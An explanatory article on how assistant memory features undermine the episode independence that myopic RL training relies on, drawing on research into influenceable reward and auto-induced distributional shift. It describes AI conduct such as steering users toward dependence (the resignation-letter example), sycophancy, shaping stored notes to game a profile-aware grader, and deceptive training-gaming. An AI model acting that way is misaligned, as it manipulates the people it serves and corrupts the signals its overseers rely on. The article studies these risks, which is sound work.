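# Memory, Personalization and the Assumption That an AI Assistant's Conversations Are Independent

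## What is an episode, and why does short-sighted training need episodes to be independent?

Episode independence is an assumption about how AI systems learn from reward. For a chat assistant, it means that what the assistant does in one conversation doesn't affect the starting conditions or the score of any other conversation. If the assumption holds, training that scores conversations one at a time gives an assistant nothing to gain from influencing a user over weeks or months, because the effort can't raise the score of a later conversation. The assumption was close to true for the first chat assistants, but it is much less obviously true for assistants that save notes about their users and use those notes in the next chat.

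### Reward, policy and episode in one exchange

Suppose a user pastes a resignation letter into a chat window and asks whether it is ready to send. The language model behind the assistant might, for example, praise the letter or warn that the second paragraph insults the user's manager. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that takes an input (here the request and the letter) and gives each possible response a probability. Say that praise initially has a probability of 60% and the warning 30%.

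Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities using a numerical score called the reward. The policy produces a response, the response gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the scores come indirectly from people. Human raters compare responses to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then trains on the reward model's scores. If raters tend to prefer the reply that catches the insult, its probability rises from 30%.

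An episode is the stretch of behaviour that training scores together. In classic reinforcement learning it can be long. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a cart that has to balance a pole. Each push starts from where the last one left the cart, and the aim is to collect the largest total reward before the pole falls. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. RLHF usually drops nearly all of this. Each episode then consists of one prompt drawn from a dataset, the model's completion, and the reward model's score. The completion does not determine which prompt comes next.

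*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same arrangement as a bandit problem. The learner sees a context and produces an entire response as a single action, then receives one reward and the episode ends. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), which compares RLHF methods, states that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem reduces to a bandit problem when actions have no effect on the next state. Developers who use the bandit setup for a chat assistant rely on this condition, even if no one has checked that it holds.

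They can also treat a whole conversation as one episode and score it at the end. Training then rewards an early turn for what it makes possible later in the conversation, which is often the point, since a good clarifying question is worth little by itself. But the same worry then applies to what happens after the conversation ends.

### The notation, and what independence buys

Number one user's conversations k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let m_k be the state of the user and of the memory store when conversation k begins, where the memory store means any saved notes, summaries or past chats that the system can place in the model's input. Let a_k be the assistant's behaviour in that conversation and r(m_k, a_k) the reward it earns. The next conversation then starts from

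m_(k+1) = f(m_k, a_k).

The function f is a simplification, because events the assistant had no part in also affect a person between two chats. It can be read as including that chance element. The user is part of m_k because people's judgments change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting an action change both the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state", which covers beliefs, moods, preferences and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the system does. An assistant with no memory store can therefore still break independence if the same person comes back to rate it, because the user remembers earlier conversations.

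Independence means that a_k has no effect on m_(k+1). To see what this buys, write V(m) for the total reward to expect from all later conversations when the next one starts in state m, and compare two possible responses, a and b. Over the whole series, the advantage of b over a is

[r(m_k, b) − r(m_k, a)] + [V(f(m_k, b)) − V(f(m_k, a))].

The first bracket is the difference in today's score, and the second is the difference in all later scores. In the resignation letter example, response a names the insult and suggests showing the letter to a friend who knows the manager. Response b also names the insult, but adds that friends rarely understand these things and that the user should bring such decisions to the assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scores 7 and b scores 6 because it is a little cloying. Suppose also that b leaves the user more reliant and less critical, so that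 each of the next four conversations scores 8 instead of 7. The first bracket is then −1 and the second is +4, so b's total is 3 higher than a's.

If conversations are independent, the second bracket is zero for every pair of responses, so the best response for today's conversation is also the best for the whole series. A training method that optimizes for one conversation will therefore favor the same response as one that optimizes for the total over a hundred, almost regardless of how the method works internally.

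Myopic training gives each episode's behaviour credit only for that episode's reward, so it leaves the second bracket out of the sum. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a short-sighted training method, describes this as choosing the action with the highest immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to zero or cutting the horizon to one step. There are therefore two separate reasons to expect no reward for response b: either the later gain does not exist, or it exists and training ignores it. When episodes are independent, the first reason is enough. When they are not, the expectation depends entirely on the training procedure really being as short-sighted as its description. Short-sighted training needs independence as a guarantee that holds even if some details of the procedure are wrong.

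### Why people worried about manipulation like short horizons

Much manipulation lowers reward at first, because it makes answers awkward or worse, and raises it later. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially hates conspiracy content, so the first attempt to influence him earns −100. Once converted, he loves it, and each further round of it earns +100. The running total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes total reward over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob, while one that looks only one step ahead will leave him alone.

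Carroll and colleagues use cases like this to show two effects of a short horizon. Influence that takes N steps to carry out cannot occur in training with a horizon shorter than N, and influence that fits within the horizon may still not be worthwhile if its benefits arrive too late to count. Farquhar and colleagues prove a more precise result for their own setup, using the notion of a control incentive. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has a control incentive over every later state and reward, whereas with their method it has one over only the current state and reward.

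The proof is the best reason to think that myopic training might work without independence, because it does not assume that steps are independent. It does assume that the reward for an action does not depend on the action's actual outcome. When the DeepMind team let approval depend on observed outcomes, multi-step cheating could return even though the optimization was still myopic.

The idea is attractive because it does not require anyone to catch the manipulation. A rater shown response b on its own might find nothing wrong with it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make the general case with a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They call the second an example of auto-induced distributional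 shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. A designer who could hide the incentive to change users from the learner would discourage a whole class of strategies without having to list them. They add that this differs from rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, which would be a bad idea because people also change their minds when they hear a good argument.

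Some writers hope that myopia could also prevent deception. The post *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that one can view deception as giving up reward now for reward later, which suggests that a system confined to the present episode would have no use for it. But the post says this kind of myopia fails to rule out deception in several ways. It also distinguishes myopic training, which is about how the updates work, from myopic cognition, which is about what the resulting model computes. Training a model myopically does not guarantee that its cognition will be myopic.

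A short horizon also doesn't help with behavior that is rewarded immediately. Sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can raise the score of the response that contains it, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot fix it. A short horizon can even make things worse. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a one-step recommender serves clickbait to every new user because users become disillusioned only after the horizon ends, a loss that a longer horizon would have counted. The case for myopia therefore covers only slow influence that lowers reward before raising it.

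### Whose episode?

So far "episode" has meant whatever unit the developers score. *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's longer report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or an interaction with a user, that developers call an episode and reward at the end. The incentivized episode is the span of time within which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. Developers don't determine that span just by calling a unit an episode.

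His example is an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take +1 for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 10 for giving and 11 for taking. If not, it gets 0 for giving and 1 for taking. Taking therefore always earns one point more that day, but an agent that always gives collects 10 a day from the second day on, while one that always takes collects 1. In the notation above, m_k records what yesterday's agent did, and for the generous choice the first bracket is −1 and the second is +10.

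Carlsmith thinks that at least some training algorithms will not push the agent towards generosity, even though generous habits lead to more reward over the whole run. An update that compares taking with giving on a particular day favours taking, and it does not reinforce whatever made that day a good one. For those algorithms, the day is the incentivized episode. He calls his own understanding hazy, though, and in experiments with simple agents, Krueger and colleagues found that whether training favours such behaviour depends on the learning algorithm.

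The two concepts can differ even under ordinary training algorithms. The standard language model architecture lets training shape the computation at one position to benefit later ones, so a model can learn to prepare for later words even if we call the prediction of a single word fragment an "episode". Carroll and colleagues point to recommenders whose nominal unit is a single video recommendation but whose score is the watch time of the user's entire session.

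The length of training sets a firm upper limit on the incentivized episode. If training runs from January to July, no update can have responded to consequences more than six months away. Finding the episode's actual length within that limit requires looking at the training procedure. A reader of Carlsmith's post objected that the incentivized episode is a confused concept and that it lets him rule some things out by definition when he should only call them rare. The objection has some force, since defining the episode as the period covered by training's direct pressure gives no evidence of how long that period is. Carlsmith concedes that the episode is hard to measure and worries that his term will make people feel safer than they should. He also cautions that a model's goals may extend beyond the episode. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could still end up with the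 goal of collecting coins for all time, if that goal did well enough in the ten minutes.

### Why early chat training came close

According to Carlsmith, it is usually safe to treat the two kinds of episode as one when the reward arrives at the end of the unit, the environment resets, and actions in one unit have no obvious way of affecting another. Early chat training met all three conditions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-documented case, InstructGPT, whose training methods OpenAI largely reused for ChatGPT.

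The prompts came from a fixed set of about 31,000 that customers had already written. Each episode presented one at random and ended after the model's response was scored, so nothing the model wrote could affect which prompt came next. Each prompt arrived without any record of the model's earlier responses to the same customer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples and compare outputs, and a reward model trained on their comparisons did the scoring. The customer who had written the prompt never saw the scored response, so it could not affect their trust or habits.

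Carroll and colleagues observe that when outsiders do the rating, the direct incentive is to influence the rater. A confident tone or a bit of flattery can do that within a single response. But a rater's good opinion of one answer had no way to affect the next prompt.

Even then, the independence assumption was only approximately true. Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, so what those versions did well or badly presumably influenced what people asked, and therefore the next version's training data. But this effect was slow and spread across many users, and training never used a new model's scores to reinforce an old model's replies. For most purposes, one could treat m_(k+1) as a fresh draw from the dataset with little loss of accuracy.

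Any of the three conditions can fail on its own. If a note is saved from an earlier conversation, the next one starts with text that the assistant's replies helped to produce, instead of a blank context. With a thumbs-up button, the rating comes from a user who has talked to the assistant before and will talk to it again. In either case, f(m_k, a_k) varies with a_k and the second bracket is no longer zero. This raises the question of what training rewards when m_k depends on the assistant's earlier actions.

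## How do assistants carry information from one conversation to the next?

An assistant's reply can affect later conversations through the user and through the memory store. A user who leaves a chat more trusting or more dependent brings that to the next one. The memory store puts text from old conversations into new ones. Chatbots have always been able to affect later conversations through the user, but memory stores are recent, and in most products the model has a good deal of control over them.

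### ChatGPT's memory, from a list of notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a small test of a memory feature in February, and the full launch followed in April. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. ChatGPT wrote these "saved memories" only during conversations and kept them as a list of short notes. If a user had mentioned owning a coffee shop, ChatGPT could use that fact in a later chat about a social media post.

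OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 account of how the system developed, compares using this first version to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went stale, so in April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on the user's chat history as well. The background process behind this change, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", goes through many past conversations and composes an up-to-date set of memories without the user having to ask. For a year it only supplemented the saved notes because it wasn't good enough to work alone, but the June 2026 version, Dreaming V3, is. OpenAI gave it first to paying users in the United States, and a roughly fivefold cut in computing needs made it affordable to offer to free users too.

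OpenAI evaluates memory against three aims: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences and constraints, and staying current as time passes. A test of the first aim asks a question that depends on a fact from an earlier chat, and gives credit if the response uses the fact correctly. For the second, a tester might check whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's scores:

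| Aim | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Glasp puts factual recall for the 2024 saved memories at 41.5%. All of these scores measure whether a later answer correctly uses information from earlier conversations. They don't measure whether a note makes the user more reliant on the assistant or easier to please, and even an accurate note could do either.

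### Writing the note

Suppose the user with the resignation letter asks about a job offer a week later. For the first chat to affect the second through the memory store, something has to save part of the first chat there.

With saved memories, the model did this by sending a message to a tool named "bio", a piece of software outside the conversation. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recovered 2,050 such notes from ChatGPT histories that 80 users had donated. The stored text was the model's own message to the tool, so the model's output almost completely determined what was stored at this step. After the chat about the letter, the model could have sent "User is planning to resign" or "User brings career decisions to ChatGPT", and the tool would have saved either one.

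The model also usually decided when to save a note. Dash and colleagues searched the user message before each note for words such as "remember" and "store", and found an explicit request in only 4% of cases. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ran a similar search on memory updates from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, allowing for misspellings and several languages. They classed over 95% of the updates as automatic. A keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways, but such requests would have to be very common to change this conclusion.

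Users still supply most of the content. On average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared in the user's message history or in earlier notes. Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each note followed from that history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that last group probably drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. So the assistant mostly controls which facts to keep and how to word them. It also has some indirect control over the facts themselves, because users' answers to its questions, such as whom they normally talk to about work, can end up in a note.

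Both sets of notes predate Dreaming V3, which writes memories in a background process instead of during the conversation. A reply in the chat no longer directly determines the stored text, but it can affect what the user says next, and it becomes part of the history that the background process draws on. The user has even less influence over the timing than before, since memories can change while no one is chatting.

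### Condensing it

A note is much shorter than the conversation it summarizes, and it often omits the words that limited a claim. One user in the donated histories asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The user probably does like Nirvana, but hadn't said so. Zaman and Hoque found a more serious version of this problem in health conversations, where condensing turned passing symptoms into lasting traits.

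The notes also tend to record lasting information. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of them, mostly about what users wanted or intended, and much less often about passing emotions. This fits OpenAI's policy of keeping details that will be useful later. One note read "User relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT", and gave limited access to doctors and a lack of money as the reasons. A model given this note in a later chat has evidence that the user depends on its advice.

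*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the assistant in a new one. The assistants' stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and the assistants relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes.

Dreaming also revises memories over time. In OpenAI's example, the system stores that a user is going to Singapore in July and later changes this to say that the user went, so that the assistant doesn't recommend Singapore takeaways to someone who is back in California. But trips get cancelled, so unless a later chat mentions the trip, the system has changed the memory based only on a model's guess.

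### Bringing it back into the input

Stored text affects an answer only if it is included in the model's input. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that the system may add relevant information from past chats to new ones, much as it adds custom instructions, the standing guidance that users write. When the user asks about the job offer, the model's input might contain the question, some general instructions and a line about the planned resignation. The model uses all of this text to produce its answer.

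The way text from earlier conversations is added to new ones has varied. In September 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) reported in *Claude Memory* on findings by Shlok Khemani, who had reverse-engineered both ChatGPT and Claude. At the time, ChatGPT placed details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one. Its history of recent chats included the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. This reassured Willison, who likes to open a new chat when a model gets stuck on a bug and had worried that the bad reasoning would follow. Leaving out the replies removes the most direct way for one answer to affect the next, although the notes the model had written could still bring its words into a new conversation.

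OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a more selective system. ChatGPT looks for context when it is likely to improve a response, and selects what is relevant from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It can also use remembered details to word a web search, so memory can affect which pages the model reads before answering. When ChatGPT selects context, the model's earlier outputs can be part of the text available to retrieve, and their wording can also make a particular memory look relevant.

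### What users can see and change

Users can check some of what an assistant carries over between conversations. ChatGPT's memory summary page summarizes what the system may use, and users can correct it, tell ChatGPT not to mention something again, or delete the remembered information and turn memory off. A list of sources may appear below a personalized answer. In a temporary chat, users can choose whether to draw on existing memories, and the chat creates no new ones.

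OpenAI acknowledges that these controls have gaps. The summary omits some details, the list of sources may not show everything that affected a response, and asking ChatGPT not to mention a fact doesn't delete it. Deleting a chat can leave behind a saved memory that came from it.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tried to measure the gap between the memories users can see and what assistants store. The researchers invented two users with about 83 personal attributes each, choosing unusual values that the assistants were unlikely to guess. They had these users chat with five assistants in June and July 2026, then deleted the chat histories and compared the visible memories with what the assistants revealed when asked. On average, the visible memories showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. All five assistants also revealed some information after a full deletion,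 although the researchers waited only 48 hours and OpenAI allows up to 30 days for some deletions.

In the same audit, when nobody asked the products to remember anything, ChatGPT stored 80.7% of the attributes, Copilot 39.8%, Gemini 33.7% and Claude 31.3%. When the invented users pasted in documents containing words like "remember", Copilot's share rose to 65.1% and Claude's to 47.0%. What a product stores can therefore depend on a phrase that neither the user nor the model wrote. The audit used only two invented users on free accounts, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

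### Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika

Anthropic has used three memory designs for Claude in little over a year. In September 2025, the version Willison described started each chat without information from earlier ones and searched old conversations only on request. Another version condensed the user's chats into a summary every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now saves short files on separate topics during the chat, and users can read, edit or delete each one. By default it doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that Claude saves topics on its own as well as on request, and that paying users can still have it search old chats, with each search visible in the conversation. Claude has similar control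 over the files to what ChatGPT had with its "bio" tool, but users can read the complete text.

Google's Gemini draws more heavily on material from outside the conversation. In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that connects Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Android Authority (2026) reports that Gemini retrieves only the most relevant items when it needs them. Gemini's earlier replies have little influence on this kind of input, since they did not affect the contents of, for example, an old email from a tire shop. But Google also lists past Gemini chats among the sources, and earlier replies do influence input drawn from those.

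Copilot's list of saved memories, as Microsoft describes it, is closer to ChatGPT's original one. Copilot notifies the user when it has saved something, then merges related memories and updates old ones automatically. Microsoft also planned to finish extending personalization based on chat history to users of its workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, by late October 2026.

Replika, an app that offers emotional companionship, also keeps a long-term memory. In a preliminary test by Jarin and colleagues, it stored all twelve attributes tested, whether or not the user asked it to. In the main audit, Replika and ChatGPT together accounted for most of the highly sensitive information.

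### Text in the input or changes in the weights

All of these companies describe memory as text that their systems save or look up, although they don't publish the full designs. A developer could instead store what it learns about a user in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *On the Way to LLM Personalization* (Magister, Metcalf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called PLUM that turns a user's past conversations into question-and-answer pairs and uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Across 100 conversations, PLUM answered with 81.5% accuracy, which was competitive with a system that looked up the old text.

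In the notation of the previous section, a text memory changes m_k but not the policy, while an adapter changes the policy, so two users' versions answer the same input differently. An adapter is also harder to inspect. A user can delete the sentence "User likes Nirvana" from a text memory, but no single weight in an adapter holds that fact. The model also has less direct control over what an adapter stores, because that depends on which parts of the conversation become training examples.

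Information can also carry over more slowly, through changes to a model's weights. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the account holder opts out. One person's conversations can therefore slightly affect the assistant that everyone uses.

### What machine memory adds to human memory

The information carried between conversations, m_k, has two parts, which are the state of the user's mind, u_k, and the stored notes and past chats, n_k. The assistant's behaviour a_k can change both parts. The policy receives text from n_k as input, but it never receives u_k and can only infer the user's state from what the user types.

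Without a memory store, an assistant cannot recognize a returning user. Response b, which told the user that friends rarely understand these things, could still have made the person more reliant, but in the next chat the model would have had no record of the response or its effect. Any strategy for increasing reliance over several conversations would have had to use the same lines on everyone. With notes, the assistant can recognize the individual and treat someone who "relies heavily" on it differently from a newcomer, though training may or may not give it a reason to do so.

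Machine memory also creates a loop, because the model's outputs come back as its inputs. The assistant writes a note, reads it in a later chat and may write another note based on it. Dash and colleagues suspect that earlier notes shape later ones, because the overlap between a note and its possible sources rose from 63% to 84% when they counted the user's older history and notes as sources along with the current conversation. This is weak evidence, since a longer text will contain more of any note's words by chance. But the loop exists in any system that shows a model its own notes.

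One inference can affect many answers. In OpenAI's demonstration of a Singapore itinerary, ChatGPT remembers that the user needs strong air conditioning and dislikes cramped solo seating. Those two details influence the choice of hotel, the timing of walks and the restaurants for the first night, and they would apply to the next trip too. If one of them were wrong, the mistake would recur until the user noticed it or the system revised it. A human adviser can make such a mistake too, but the client usually hears other people's advice, and the adviser's memory fades.

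Some assistants can now start conversations themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company introduced "dots", agents that keep working between chats, in September 2026 and began letting them text users first in October. A dot has the same memory in text messages as in the app, so a note can now influence what the assistant brings up as well as how it answers.

The privacy controls affect only n_k, the memory store. Deleting the note about relying on ChatGPT does not make the user less reliant on it, and a temporary chat can still change the user's mind even though it leaves nothing in the store.

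## How can influence in one conversation pay off in a later one?

A saved note or a more trusting user changes the next conversation, but this matters for training only if it also changes a later score. The assistant can affect later scores in at least five ways. It can learn facts that improve its later help; store a description of the user that makes it easier for later answers to score well; change the user's tastes, beliefs or trust; affect which users come back; or shape the profile that a grader uses to judge it. Some of these are why people want an assistant with memory, while others raise the score by changing how answers are judged rather than by making them better.

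### Five routes to a better score

Suppose that before commenting on the resignation letter, the assistant asks why the user wants to leave, and the user mentions a three-hour commute. A week later the user brings in a job offer, and the assistant points out that the new office is even farther away. The question slightly inconvenienced the user in the first chat but improved the answer in the second. Learning facts this way is useful, provided the user is happy for the assistant to keep them, and developers want more of it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) presents a test of whether a personal agent, an assistant that handles things like messages and scheduling, can learn from a user's reactions how that user wants it to behave. None of the four memory systems tested made the agent reliable at this.

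A stored description of the user can also raise the assistant's later scores by making its task easier. For example, a user hurrying for a train asks for a short answer, and the assistant saves "User prefers brief answers without caveats." Months later, the user asks whether to sign a contract. A confident two-line answer fits the note and takes less skill than explaining the risks, although the user wasn't thinking about contracts when asking for brevity. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how much such notes can change an answer. With neutral memories, two models never chose an option for the user without mentioning the trade-off. With a preference planted in memory, they chose without mentioning it in 80–95% of answers. This shows that the notes have a large effect, but not that assistants write them to make later tasks easier.

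Whether such a note is objectionable depends on its accuracy and on where the assistant applies it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts personalizing tone, format and length, but wants factual accuracy and safety-critical information to stay the same for everyone. By that standard, the note can shorten the contract answer but can't remove the warning. A training score may not reflect this distinction. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) includes a comparison method in which one model writes a user profile and is rewarded for how well a second model does a later task with it. If the task has a known correct answer, this mostly rewards accurate profiles. If user ratings replaced the correct answer, it would reward any profile that led to well-rated answers.

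The assistant can also change the user. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts. A user who has become surer of the story may well give higher ratings to an assistant that agrees with it. But an assistant that teaches someone to read medical studies also changes that person's beliefs and tastes, and may get better ratings for careful answers afterwards. How serious the influence is depends on the case, including how deep the change goes. Getting someone used to bullet points, for example, is less serious than changing whom they trust. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish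 passing wants, practical goals, a person's identity and their values.

Scores can rise even if no user changes. Suppose ten people ask an assistant to review their business plans. Five like its gentle reviews and rate them 0.9, while five want tougher criticism and rate them 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If the assistant becomes so flattering that the five critics leave, the average rises to 0.9 without anyone getting better help. If the developer adds up the scores instead, losing the critics lowers the total from 7 to 4.5, so the assistant is no longer rewarded for driving them away. But a total also rewards anything that brings people back more often, whether good advice or dependence. It is fine for an assistant to change who comes back by giving useful help, but objectionable to do so by driving off its critics or making people feel unable to manage without it.

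The last way influence in one conversation can raise the score in a later one is through the grader. *PRISM* (2026), a system for personalizing language models, uses a grader that sees the user's profile. A correct answer scores 0.5 if its reasoning fits the profile and 0.3 if it deviates somewhat. In the example given to the grader, the user is under pressure at work and wants more time with their children. An answer that correctly recommends badminton scores only 0.3 unless it explains how the exercise could relieve stress or involve the family. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) also rewards responses for fitting a user's persona and preferences.

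This is reasonable as long as the assistant can't influence the profile. But suppose the assistant's notes become part of the profile, and one reads "User values decisive advice and dislikes being told to ask other people." Decisive advice will then score higher, even if the user hasn't changed and never reads the note. Recording a preference accurately is harmless, but shaping the record to get better marks is objectionable because it raises the score without improving the help. The grader can also keep using a preference the user has dropped. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to a person's past selves and none to their future ones.

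### Two conversations, two answers

An example with invented scores from 0 to 1 shows when these routes matter for training. A plain answer scores 0.7 today, and the next conversation also scores 0.7. A steering answer, perhaps one that encourages the user to rely on the assistant, is a little awkward and scores 0.6 today, but it raises the next conversation's score to 0.9.

| Answer | Today | Next time | Total |
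|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Steering, awkward today | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Steering, pleasing today | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

In the first conversation, the plain answer scores higher than the awkward steering one, by 0.7 to 0.6. Steering scores higher over the two conversations together, by 1.5 to 1.4, because it raises the second conversation's score from 0.7 to 0.9. If the second score is multiplied by a discount factor γ, steering has the higher total when 0.6 + 0.9γ > 0.7 + 0.7γ, which simplifies to γ > 0.5.

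The chance that the user comes back works the same way as γ. If 40% of users return whichever answer they get, the expected total is 0.98 for the plain answer and 0.96 for the steering one. But if the steering answer raises the return rate to 50%, its total becomes 1.05. So a modest effect on the return rate can make steering worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be.

In the last row, the steering answer scores 0.8 in the first conversation, higher than the plain answer, so myopic training no longer protects the user. The training reinforces the steering answer because it pleases the user in that conversation, and the user gets steered as a by-product.

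Flattery may often work like this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on chatbot advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and said they were more willing to use it again, while becoming surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The same answers that earned higher ratings also created the conditions for later influence. The experiments measured people's intention to return, but not the ratings they would have given next time, so they support the 0.8 in the table better than the 0.9.

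### When the person giving the score changes

The table doesn't show who awards the 0.9. If the user does, the first answer may already have changed that user. Carroll and colleagues built a framework for this situation, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function R. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of possible cognitive states for the person and give each cognitive state θ its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule then covers both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state.

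The earlier notation combined the user and the memory store in m_k. Separating out θ makes it possible to ask how a person in one state of mind would judge something that happens while they are in another. For example, someone can object today to an assistant flattering them next year, even if they would enjoy the flattery by then.

In the full version of the example about Bob and conspiracy content, doing nothing has a score too. Natural Bob gives the content −100 and being left alone +10, while influenced Bob gives the content +100 and being left alone −100. If the system does nothing for a step, influenced Bob goes back to his natural state. The two policies compare as follows:

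| Steps | Running total, always influence | Running total, do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

The total for influence uses natural Bob's judgment for the first step and influenced Bob's for the others. Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come close to maximizing it. A chat assistant trained on the sum of a user's ratings over several conversations would do something similar. If natural Bob judged all three steps, influence would score −300 and doing nothing +30. If influenced Bob judged them all, influence would score +300 and doing nothing −300. No policy is best by both standards, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

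Letting one version of Bob judge everything doesn't solve the problem. If the initial Bob judges, natural Bob is safe. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measure his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. This is called reward lock-in, and an old user profile could have the same effect. If the final Bob judges, converting him is rewarded even over a single step, because the converted Bob approves. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either can encourage undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

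### What a longer or shorter horizon changes

Under the framework, a system influences a person if what happens to the person differs from what would have happened had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person, whether or not the system has anything like an intention to do so. The length of the horizon affects these incentives in three ways.

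Plans that span several conversations can have more steps than plans limited to one. These longer plans can be harmful, such as slowly weakening someone's trust in their friends, or good, such as teaching a difficult idea.

A longer horizon also gives the later gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial loss of reward, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back after changing from the first state to the second. If the average reward available in the long run is higher after the change than without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change. The size of the initial loss affects only how long the horizon has to be.

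The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can hide the drawbacks of influence. Suppose an assistant gives an overconfident answer. The user is impressed and rates the conversation 0.8, then finds out the answer was wrong and rates the next conversation 0.4. With a plain answer, both ratings would have been 0.7. The plain answer has the higher total over two conversations (1.4 to 1.2), but the overconfident answer scores higher over one (0.8 to 0.7). Shortening the horizon therefore creates an incentive to be overconfident. The clickbait example has the same structure, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

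Lengthening the horizon might remove the incentive for clickbait but create one for building addictive habits. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the incentive for influence exists only when the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps long. A developer therefore can't pick a length that is safe against every kind of influence, and would need to know which kinds are likely in a given product.

Bob's case also shows a problem with myopic training when users arrive already influenced. A system that looks one step ahead won't convert natural Bob, but once he is influenced it keeps showing him conspiracy content, because that now earns +100 immediately. This happens even if he picked up the belief from a friend or from an earlier answer that happened to please him. With a returning user, myopic training may therefore give the assistant no reason to start a harmful change but still reward it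 for keeping the change going.

### Isn't this what a good tutor does?

One objection is that good professionals also provide carry-over. A French tutor who makes a student struggle through a sentence instead of translating it lowers the student's satisfaction today so that next month's lessons go better. A doctor who asks a long list of questions at the first appointment makes a similar trade. Either could score 0.6 now and 0.9 later, the same as the awkward steering answer. A rule against influencing later conversations would forbid both.

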